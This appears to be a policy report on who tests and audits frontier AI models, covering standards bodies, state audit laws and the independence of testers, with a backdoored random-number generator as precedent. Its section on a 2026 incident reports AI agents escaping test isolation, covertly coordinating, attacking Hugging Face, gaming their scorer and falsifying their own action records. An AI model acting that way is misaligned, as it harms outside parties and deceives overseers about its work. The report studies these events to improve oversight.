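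Concern about the NSA's influence on a technical standard has a precedent. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2006 NIST recommended four random-number generators, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. In each round the generator outputs the first coordinate of *sQ*, with 16 bits removed, and uses the first coordinate of *sP* as the next secret number.

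Whoever chose the points could have picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. Somebody who knows *d* can take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, and check the candidates against the next output to find the right point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which reveals the next secret number and so every output after it. Without *d*, the same numbers look random.

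Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but they couldn't show that anyone had *d*. The generator stayed in the standard for another six years. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA appeared to have engineered the weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from the standard in 2014. An outside committee that reviewed the affair told NIST to build enough in-house expertise to reject the NSA's advice when necessary.

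There is no evidence that the NSA has rigged its AI benchmark, and its secret advice has sometimes helped. In the 1970s academics distrusted the unexplained tables inside the Data Encryption Standard, on which the agency had advised. The tables turned out to resist a method of attack that researchers outside government didn't publish until around 1990. Outsiders couldn't tell the good advice from the bad when they received it, but in both cases they eventually worked it out because they could read the standard. They can't read the classified benchmark for covered models, and NIST, which might have learned from the experience, is only consulted.

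The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting an outside assessor between the developer and the NSA. The assessors would be federally funded research and development centers, which are non-profit or university laboratories that work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. The federation suggests four: a security centre run by MITRE, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

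This would be a real improvement, since a second team could catch mistakes without anyone having to declassify the benchmark. But the assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The Institute for Defense Analyses' centre is an especially doubtful candidate because the NSA sponsors it. The proposal would be stronger if the NSA had to explain in writing, to the congressional intelligence committees, any decision that went against the assessor's findings.

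*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes separating the roles further. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and publish them within six months, and independent examiners would check safeguards from inside the companies, much as federal supervisors work inside large banks. Outsiders could then object to the published levels, which the present order doesn't let them do. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the system would again leave out election harm.

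### Should a government in office test for election harm?

Leaving elections out may be wise. A cyber tester can favour a company, but an election tester can favour the people who appoint it.

A government laboratory could mislead voters without falsifying any results. Suppose it tests six chatbots a month before an election and finds that three lean slightly towards the president's party and three towards the opposition. If it publishes only the results for the three that favour the opposition, voters will get a false picture even though every number is correct. It could achieve nearly the same effect by publishing those three results before the election and the rest after it, blaming the delay on quality checks.

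The laboratory might put pressure on developers even without publishing its results. A developer waiting for a government decision on its next model has a reason to avoid annoying the government, and could do so by softening what its chatbot says about the president. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. Protect Democracy is the administration's opponent in court, so readers should treat its account with some care. Still, a developer could feel pressure merely from believing that retaliation is possible. The lawsuit concerns secrecy and includes no request about election testing, but secrecy would make such pressure very hard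 to detect.

The federal government has already started to define political neutrality for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A buyer may reasonably ask for a neutral product, and vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. But the only dogma named in that definition is one that the president's opponents tend to support. A later president could replace it with an example from the other side, just as Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. The same chatbot could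 then pass as neutral under one president and fail under the next, even if its answers hadn't changed.

Developers can refuse to sell to the government, at some cost. If a public laboratory applied the same definition to every chatbot, developers could not avoid it by refusing those sales.

### Ways to limit the conflict of interest

The simplest reply from supporters of public testing is that the laboratory should publish its methods so that anyone can repeat the test. That would expose false scores, and a commitment to publish every result on a fixed date would stop the trick with the six chatbots. Publication does less to prevent bias in the choice of questions. A test with 50 questions about crime and immigration and five about health care could be repeatable and still favor one party. The public would also have to take any secret questions on trust until after the vote.

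A board with members from both main parties could choose the questions. The United States already has similar bodies. The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting machines, has four seats divided between the parties and needs three votes to act. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, needs four votes out of six and often deadlocks. After several departures in spring 2025, it had too few members to act. Deadlock might be tolerable on a test for political slant, because having no official score is better than having one that a single party controls, but it would be a serious failure if a model were giving voters the wrong registration deadline a week before the real one. A two-party board also has no seat for independents or small parties.

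Independent public bodies can do this testing better than ministries. The Dutch data protection authority, which tested chatbots' voting advice in 2025, doesn't take orders from ministers on its investigations. It published the results during the campaign, and they didn't favor any one political side. National electoral commissions could do similar work in countries that have them. In the United States, states and counties run elections, and many chief election officials are party politicians. In 2018 Brian Kemp oversaw Georgia's election as secretary of state while he was a candidate for governor. Formal independence also needs defending. When Trump ordered the Election Assistance Commission in March 2025 to require documentary proof of citizenship on the federal voter registration form, a court blocked the order.

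The most practical reply is to limit public testers to questions with official answers, such as a county's published polling hours or a deadline set by the legislature. This leaves them little room for opinion and still covers the mistakes most likely to make someone lose their vote. Testers who don't answer to a candidate would handle slant and persuasion. A state could test models on its own rules, which it knows best, and report errors directly to the developer.

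Even here, the tester has some discretion over which questions to ask and how to grade an incomplete answer. A government might also change the official answer to suit itself. If a secretary of state puts out misleading guidance about mail ballots, a test based on that guidance would pass a chatbot that repeats it and fail one that cites the statute. The answer key should therefore rest on laws, court rulings and certified results, and use officials' web pages only where they agree with those sources.

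The winner of the 2020 presidential election is a good test of that rule. States certified the results and Congress counted the electoral votes, so the official answer is Joe Biden. Donald Trump has long maintained that he won. To apply the rule, a federal laboratory that reports to him would have to mark a chatbot wrong for saying he won, and its staff would need to believe they would keep their jobs after doing so.

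## Private testers, who pays them, and the laws that license them

Private testers can judge slant and persuasion without answering to a candidate, but many need the companies they test to invite them, pay them, or give them a version of the model with its safeguards off.

### Four questions about independence

A tester is independent of a developer to the extent that the developer doesn't control who does the testing, what the testers look into, who pays them, what they see, or what they may publish.

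Payment can matter less than the other three, though it gets the most attention. Suppose a city charges every restaurant a fee to fund inspectors who arrive unannounced, open any refrigerator and post the result on the door. The restaurants pay for the inspections but have no control over them. These inspectors are much more independent than a food writer who refuses all payment but comes on the day the owner suggests, looks in the refrigerators the owner unlocks and lets the owner edit the article.

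The answers also depend on the kind of test. A group that checks what chatbots tell voters can choose the products, pay for ordinary accounts and publish without asking anyone. A group that tests how well a closed model can hack usually needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Dependence on developers is therefore a bigger problem for cyber testing than for election testing, though the reverse is true for government testers.

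### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then brought in METR, a non-profit that had reviewed several of its earlier models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work and its terms in unusual detail.

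The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had discovered a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, although early accounts had said they were trying to steal the answers. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications.

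None of this flatters OpenAI, and it was published. The terms still left OpenAI with a good deal of control on all four questions.

OpenAI asked METR to take part, according to Fortune (2026). It also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigation also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. It did not cover whether agents had used the same message board to attack other targets, although The Decoder reports that credentials on four other platforms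 were compromised.

METR took no fee, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 for each record examined. Even without salaries, that sum is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole audit at their lowest assurance level. METR could hardly have started without these credits or an equally large budget of its own.

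OpenAI controlled access to its records. The researchers couldn't search its systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI gave them a lot. The first visit, which was supposed to be the only one, lasted two days and covered about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300. The extra visits changed the findings. The researchers had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one directing much of the others' work. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, METR would have published a poorer report and would have had no right to complain.

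They could check some of what OpenAI gave them. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They had to take OpenAI's word for other things, such as that nothing important had happened in a ten-day gap before the attack. Nobody could question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

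OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. As a safeguard, METR stated at the front of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and reported that it had not. These terms are better than those of an earlier review, for which METR needed OpenAI's approval of the whole post (METR, 2025). Readers still have to rely on METR's word that the omissions don't matter.

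The authors also admit to a subtler pressure, which even an unpaid tester can feel. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page one. METR's account doesn't confirm OpenAI's, because METR hadn't seen OpenAI's beforehand and checking it was out of scope.

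### An investigation done mostly by the suspect's relatives

Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, notes a limit that METR also stressed. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to be careful with the results. The first is that the agents doing the analysis made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, so the researchers could only spot-check it.

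The researchers also worry about bias, because the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent description. The model's analysis didn't make clear that the change was malicious. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too severe, since the other agents had approved the change.

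Finally, they couldn't rule out that the model was lying. They noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

Using a different company's model would reduce the second and third problems, but it would mean sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor, and OpenAI's credits can't pay for a competitor's model. A tester with its own money and computers could run an open-weight model instead. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) connects the episode to California's new law on private verifiers, and contrasts OpenAI's credits with the 60 independent experts that Europe appointed in June. The comparison is fair on who chooses the experts, though the 60 experts would have had the same large number of records to review.

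### What the state laws require

Four states have passed laws that relate to private testing. The laws do quite different things, and no one is yet required to undergo an audit.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose, in a published framework, how they use third parties, but it doesn't require them to use any. A comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds the same gap in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

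Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 2028, the act requires a yearly independent audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all "reasonably necessary" materials, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

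The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, which covers the framework, the reports published with each model, and truthful statements about risk. The auditor is therefore checking claims about process and doesn't have to test a model. The act requires developers to define thresholds but doesn't set them, so a company with undemanding thresholds could still pass. The auditor also needn't check whether the developer reported serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section.

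Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with its own redactions, and explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get redacted copies. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum penalty for skipping a first audit is thus about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost. Even the larger penalty is only 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

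California's second law, SB 813, creates the independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor that the state has designated as an expert in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for withdrawing a designation. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but one that does may pay it at market rates, again on condition that payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year an IVO reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not on its findings.

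A company might still want an audit because it could help in a lawsuit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill gave developers much more protection. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given every developer a strong reason to buy a certificate, and a reason to look for the most lenient seller.

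Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September, CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors. The version of the bill that CalMatters tracked in June set a deadline of January 2029 for the registry. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, writes in its overview *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that unregistered people and companies may not offer or conduct AI audits. The first Illinois audits could begin a year before the registry is due.

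Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study. A legislative commission has to recommend how the state could license IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

The table applies the four questions to METR's inquiry and to the two laws that say most about auditors.

| | METR's inquiry at OpenAI | Illinois audit, from 2028 | California IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | OpenAI | The developer | The client, if there is one |
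| Who pays? | No fee, but OpenAI gave the credits | The developer | Usually the client |
| Who controls access? | OpenAI | The law grants it; the developer sets security rules | The contract |
| Who publishes? | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | The developer, with its own redactions | Nobody has to |

The Illinois law improves on METR's terms mainly in access, since a developer can't lawfully end access after two days if the auditor still needs something. Its publication terms are arguably worse, because METR issued its own report.

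California's SB 813 also defines a covered audit narrowly, as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's inquiry into what the agents did and why wouldn't count, and neither would an ordinary test of whether a model can hack.

### Which harms the laws cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers all define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

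The definition therefore covers only some cyberattacks. It includes one in which an agent shuts down a hospital network by itself and 60 patients die, but it seems to exclude the same attack if criminals direct the model step by step, because people are supervising it.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder case because the agents acted without human direction, but nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage. It might still have been a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. One such incident is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that falsify their own records come close to meeting this definition, though a lawyer for the developer would dispute whether they showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

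The list does not include elections. A wrong registration deadline or a chatbot that quietly argues for one candidate injures nobody and damages no property. Even an agent that broke into a state's voter rolls and deleted them would qualify only if the damage exceeded $1 billion, since the attack is unlikely to injure 50 people.

SB 813 is more open because its final text lists no particular harms. The early version required applicants to have a plan for "malign persuasion" as well as cyber and weapons risks. An IVO could offer to test how models answer voters' questions, but it would need someone willing to pay for the test.

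### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed an audit requirement by early December 2026. The proposals include the draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act, and a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially until Politico published it on 16 October. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

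That wording matters for private auditors because a broad override could remove Illinois's audit duty or California's registry before either has started. Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of its own if the state agency has designated them as equivalent, which requires that they include independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. The voluntary government review under Executive Order 14409 presumably wouldn't qualify. But the equivalence requirement protects the audits only as long as Congress leaves states free to regulate.

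### The case against licensing auditors now

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before the governor signed it. It argued that the state was licensing auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what an audit should examine. Audit methods are immature, so official approval could entrench the wrong ones. Illinois's audits weaken this objection somewhat, because they start in January 2028 whatever California does, and developers will need competent auditors by then.

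The letter's complaint about qualifications is harder to answer. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, but it sets no minimum experience and requires neither accreditation nor independent proof that an applicant's methods work. The agency must publish its criteria and can make them strict, but the bill doesn't require it to make them strict. An official title could therefore make a weak auditor look strong to a judge or a customer. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors who meet Illinois's conditions. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

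The alliance would also prefer international standards to Californian ones. The two sides are fairly close on this, since the law requires the agency to align with existing standards "to the extent practicable".

The alliance feared that companies would buy audits to protect themselves in lawsuits, and it wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The final text doesn't go that far, but it does rule out liability solely for failing to meet one of the law's standards. Companies will still face some pressure to buy audits, and supporters of outside testing may see that as the law's most useful feature, since the law has no other way to create demand.

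The alliance proposes instead that companies manage risks and assess impacts themselves. These first-party assessments can be honest and useful, but OpenAI, with full access to its own records, took at least a week to notice that its models were attacking another company. The Center for Democracy and Technology favours outside assessment partly because it reduces conflicts of interest. Current laws would limit that benefit because they still let companies choose their own assessors.

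### Ways to make testers less dependent

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the testers. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the act's administrative costs, so part of the system for collecting the money is in place. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, and the fund kept $2 million in reserve for incidents, it would need $12 million a year. Split equally, that is $1.2 million each, or about a quarter of one percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The reserve would pay for the computing in five inquiries like METR's, and the testers could spend it on any company's model. However, the fund wouldn't give testers access to the models, and companies that resent their findings could lobby to shrink it.

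A clearinghouse could keep a list of qualified testers and draw one at random for each job. Suppose there are five testers and one is lenient. A developer that chooses its own tester can pick the lenient one every year, while a random draw would select that tester about one year in five. The other four would also know that they can't lose next year's contract by writing a critical report.

There is good evidence for this from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that other people would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The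 experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve alone. It is also easier to recheck a smoke measurement than a judgement about whether a company followed its framework.

The main difficulty is that very few organisations can do this work, and developers won't want testers they don't know to have access to their model weights. A developer could be allowed to reject one name, giving reasons, before another is drawn.

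*Liability.* The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. The Transparency Coalition cites this as proof that auditors have a lot to lose, but that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Making AI auditors liable for careless reports would strengthen their incentive to be careful, but the liability could far exceed their fees. If an auditor earns $1 million for an audit and has even a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 billion loss, and is liable for the whole loss, its expected cost is $10 million. No non-profit could take the job, and the auditors who did would probably retreat to statements that are hard to refute, such as "we found no evidence of material deviation". Capping liability at several times the fee, except for fraud, seems more workable.

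*Mandatory publication.* The tester, rather than the developer, could be required to publish the report by a fixed date, with a neutral reviewer to settle disputes over redactions. METR would then not have had to negotiate the wording with the company it was investigating. On its own, this requirement could backfire as long as inquiries are voluntary, because a developer that can't influence the report may not invite anyone, as METR worried.

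Publication rules therefore need a duty to grant access, which Illinois has. The state could also assign testers without changing much else in the act. The agency that collects the fees would keep a list of testers and draw a name from it.

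## What NIST and other standards bodies supply

Drawing an auditor's name from a list is fair only if every auditor on it would reach roughly the same result. Industries usually rely on standards for that, but people use the word for at least four different things. Suppose a town wants to know whether its tap water contains too much lead:

- A management standard covers how the water company organises itself, for example who is responsible for old pipes and what records they keep.
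- A test method tells a laboratory how to take a sample and measure the lead in it.
- A performance threshold is the amount that counts as too much. The World Health Organization's guideline value is 10 micrograms per litre.
- A competence standard sets out what a laboratory has to show before other people rely on its measurements.

All four kinds of standard exist in some form for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. NIST's draft guide to benchmarks describes a test method. The performance threshold is the classified score that makes a model a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409. ISO/IEC 17025 is the general competence standard for testing laboratories.

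An assurance laboratory doesn't need the management standard, because testers can measure how well a model hacks without knowing how its developer keeps records. It does need a test method to repeat its own work and a threshold to interpret its results. A competence standard gives outsiders a reason to believe those results.

Thresholds are the scarcest of the four. Developers write their own for cyber capability, the US government keeps its threshold secret, and nobody seems to have published one for wrong answers to voters. Better measurement won't fill this gap, because it can't settle the political question of how many voters in a thousand may get a wrong deadline before a chatbot has to stop answering.

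### What NIST has finished and what is still a draft

NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus. By that definition, most of NIST's own AI documents are voluntary guidelines rather than standards, though standards bodies often build on them.

The best-known guidance is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It resembles a management standard and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

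A companion document, the generative AI profile, lists twelve risks of models that produce text, images and other content. NIST finished it in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a law firm's summary. Under "information security", the profile covers attacks that a model makes easier, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and attacks on the model itself, such as theft of its weights. "Information integrity" covers large disinformation campaigns and content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction. The profile suggests actions against both risks but sets no score that a model has to reach.

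The entry on information integrity is about as close as NIST's guidance comes to election harm, and NIST may remove it. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. NIST is working on the revision. A laboratory could still test whether a model gives correct voter registration deadlines, but it might no longer be able to cite NIST's guidance as a reason.

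Most of NIST's guidance on testing itself is unfinished:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025; comments closed March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026; comments closed March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring models after release | Published |
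| AI 200-2 | Designing one's own tests | Draft, August 2026; comments closed October 2026 |
| Zero draft on documentation | What to publish about models and datasets | Draft, July 2026; comments closed September 2026 |
| Zero draft on testing | A general framework for testing | Outline, July 2025 |

AI 800-1 sets out voluntary practices for managing misuse risk. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, requested five changes in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), listing risk thresholds first. CAISI drew on its experience of testing frontier models to write AI 800-2. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

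AI 800-3 helps testers avoid counting repeated runs of one question as independent results. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 80% right, that mistake gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, when the real margin could be about 8. NIST recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each AI model. A simple one is

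ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ,

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *d*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. NIST's researchers tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

NIST uses zero drafts to try to speed up consensus on standards. It collects comments, writes as complete a draft as it can, and hands it to a private standards body, which may still change it. The draft on documentation should help testers, because it lists the facts about a model that its developer should or could publish. The draft on testing will help them less. NIST says this draft will offer a general framework and won't focus on specific methods, so a laboratory won't find out from it how many times to run a cyber range.

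AI 200-2 gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, instead of what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". This suits a hospital that wants to know whether a model can summarise the hospital's patient records, but it doesn't help two laboratories compare scores.

### How NIST keeps its test data secret

In July 2026 NIST opened a testing platform called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). In its road map, NIST (2026) explains that the main purpose of withholding the data is to stop models from training on it. The process has four steps:

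1. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that other people can't obtain, and a task to perform on it.
2. NIST sets the metric and publishes a test plan without the data.
3. A developer submits a model, and NIST runs it on the hidden data in a closed environment.
4. NIST publishes the model's name, the task, the score and its margin of error.

NIST protects data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret. Submission is voluntary. Developers learn how their model compares with others on the same questions, and data providers learn which models do best on their task without running a test themselves.

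Testing models on unpublished questions can change the results considerably. CAISI rated the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but found it significantly weaker on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had written itself and that no model could have trained on. GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at software engineering, but with a public benchmark, CAISI couldn't have ruled out that training on the questions had inflated the model's score.

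AITE doesn't yet test for hacking or election harm. Its three tasks concern quantum devices (641 trials), errors in genome data (10,000 trials) and emergencies on video (3,000 trials). NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one unnamed example model. On the genome task, the model's average error rate was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.57. If that is the plain average of false alarms and misses, the model did worse than tossing a coin, which would score 0.50. There is no pass mark, and in its *FAQs* NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data or treat a score as an endorsement.

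Frontier developers may hesitate to give a shared platform the weights of their best models. If they connected their models from their own servers instead, the hidden questions would pass through those servers. Hidden questions also become less useful with repeated use, because each score reveals a little about them. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, each of which gets about 90% of 3,000 questions right. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will score about one percentage point too high by luck alone. NIST reduces this problem by posting every submitted system's results and the organisation's name, so readers can at least see that there were 20 attempts.

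A laboratory could use the same arrangement for elections, except that it could hide only the questions, because the answers are public law. A developer that improved its chatbot's knowledge of every county's rules would be doing what voters need.

### What ISO, IEC and the European bodies cover

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct what it finds, but lets it set its own objectives. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but it provides almost no evidence of whether Mythos can write a working exploit.

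ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets competence requirements for the auditors who grant ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Those auditors need to know how AI companies manage risk, but they may never have tested a model.

ISO/IEC 17025 is much closer to what an assurance laboratory needs. It requires a laboratory to show that its staff are competent and impartial, that its methods work, that it has estimated the uncertainty of its results, and that it checks those results against other laboratories' where it can. Accreditation covers named tests, so a water laboratory may be accredited for lead but not for bacteria. An AI testing laboratory accredited for multiple-choice benchmarks would have to show separately that it could run a cyber range.

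The standard also requires laboratories that report a pass or fail to have a decision rule for handling uncertainty near the threshold. Suppose the limit is 1% wrong answers and a chatbot makes 8 mistakes in 1,000. Its measured error rate, 0.8%, is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%. The chatbot would pass at a laboratory whose rule uses the measured rate and fail at one whose rule requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, even if both laboratories graded every answer the same way.

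ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products. The person who decides on a certificate must not have taken part in the evaluation, and the certifier may not advise its clients on the product, even for free. CAISI would have trouble meeting the second requirement because it helps developers improve their models. The standard will be of little use for frontier models until somebody sets thresholds to certify against.

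NIST is helping to develop the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing, which has two parts on red teaming, and ISO/IEC 42007 on conformity assessment schemes for AI. In its ranking of priorities, NIST considers test methods ready to standardise, but thinks conformity assessment and test datasets need more scientific work first.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for "high-risk" systems. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was another management standard, this one for quality management. The high-risk category includes systems *intended* to influence how people vote. A campaign's persuasion bot would probably qualify, but a general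 chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline would not.

### When the EU's outside-evaluator duty lifts

The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month. Developers that don't sign can show compliance by other means.

Signatories to the code must always assess four systemic risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering the skill that attackers need. Harmful manipulation means enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and the code mentions damage to democratic processes. This is broader than the US state laws, which leave elections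 out, but it doesn't cover an honest mistake about a polling date, because the distortion isn't deliberate.

Signatories have to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators for each of these risks. The duty lifts in two situations:

- The model is similarly safe or safer, with respect to that risk, than a model that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the code.
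- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

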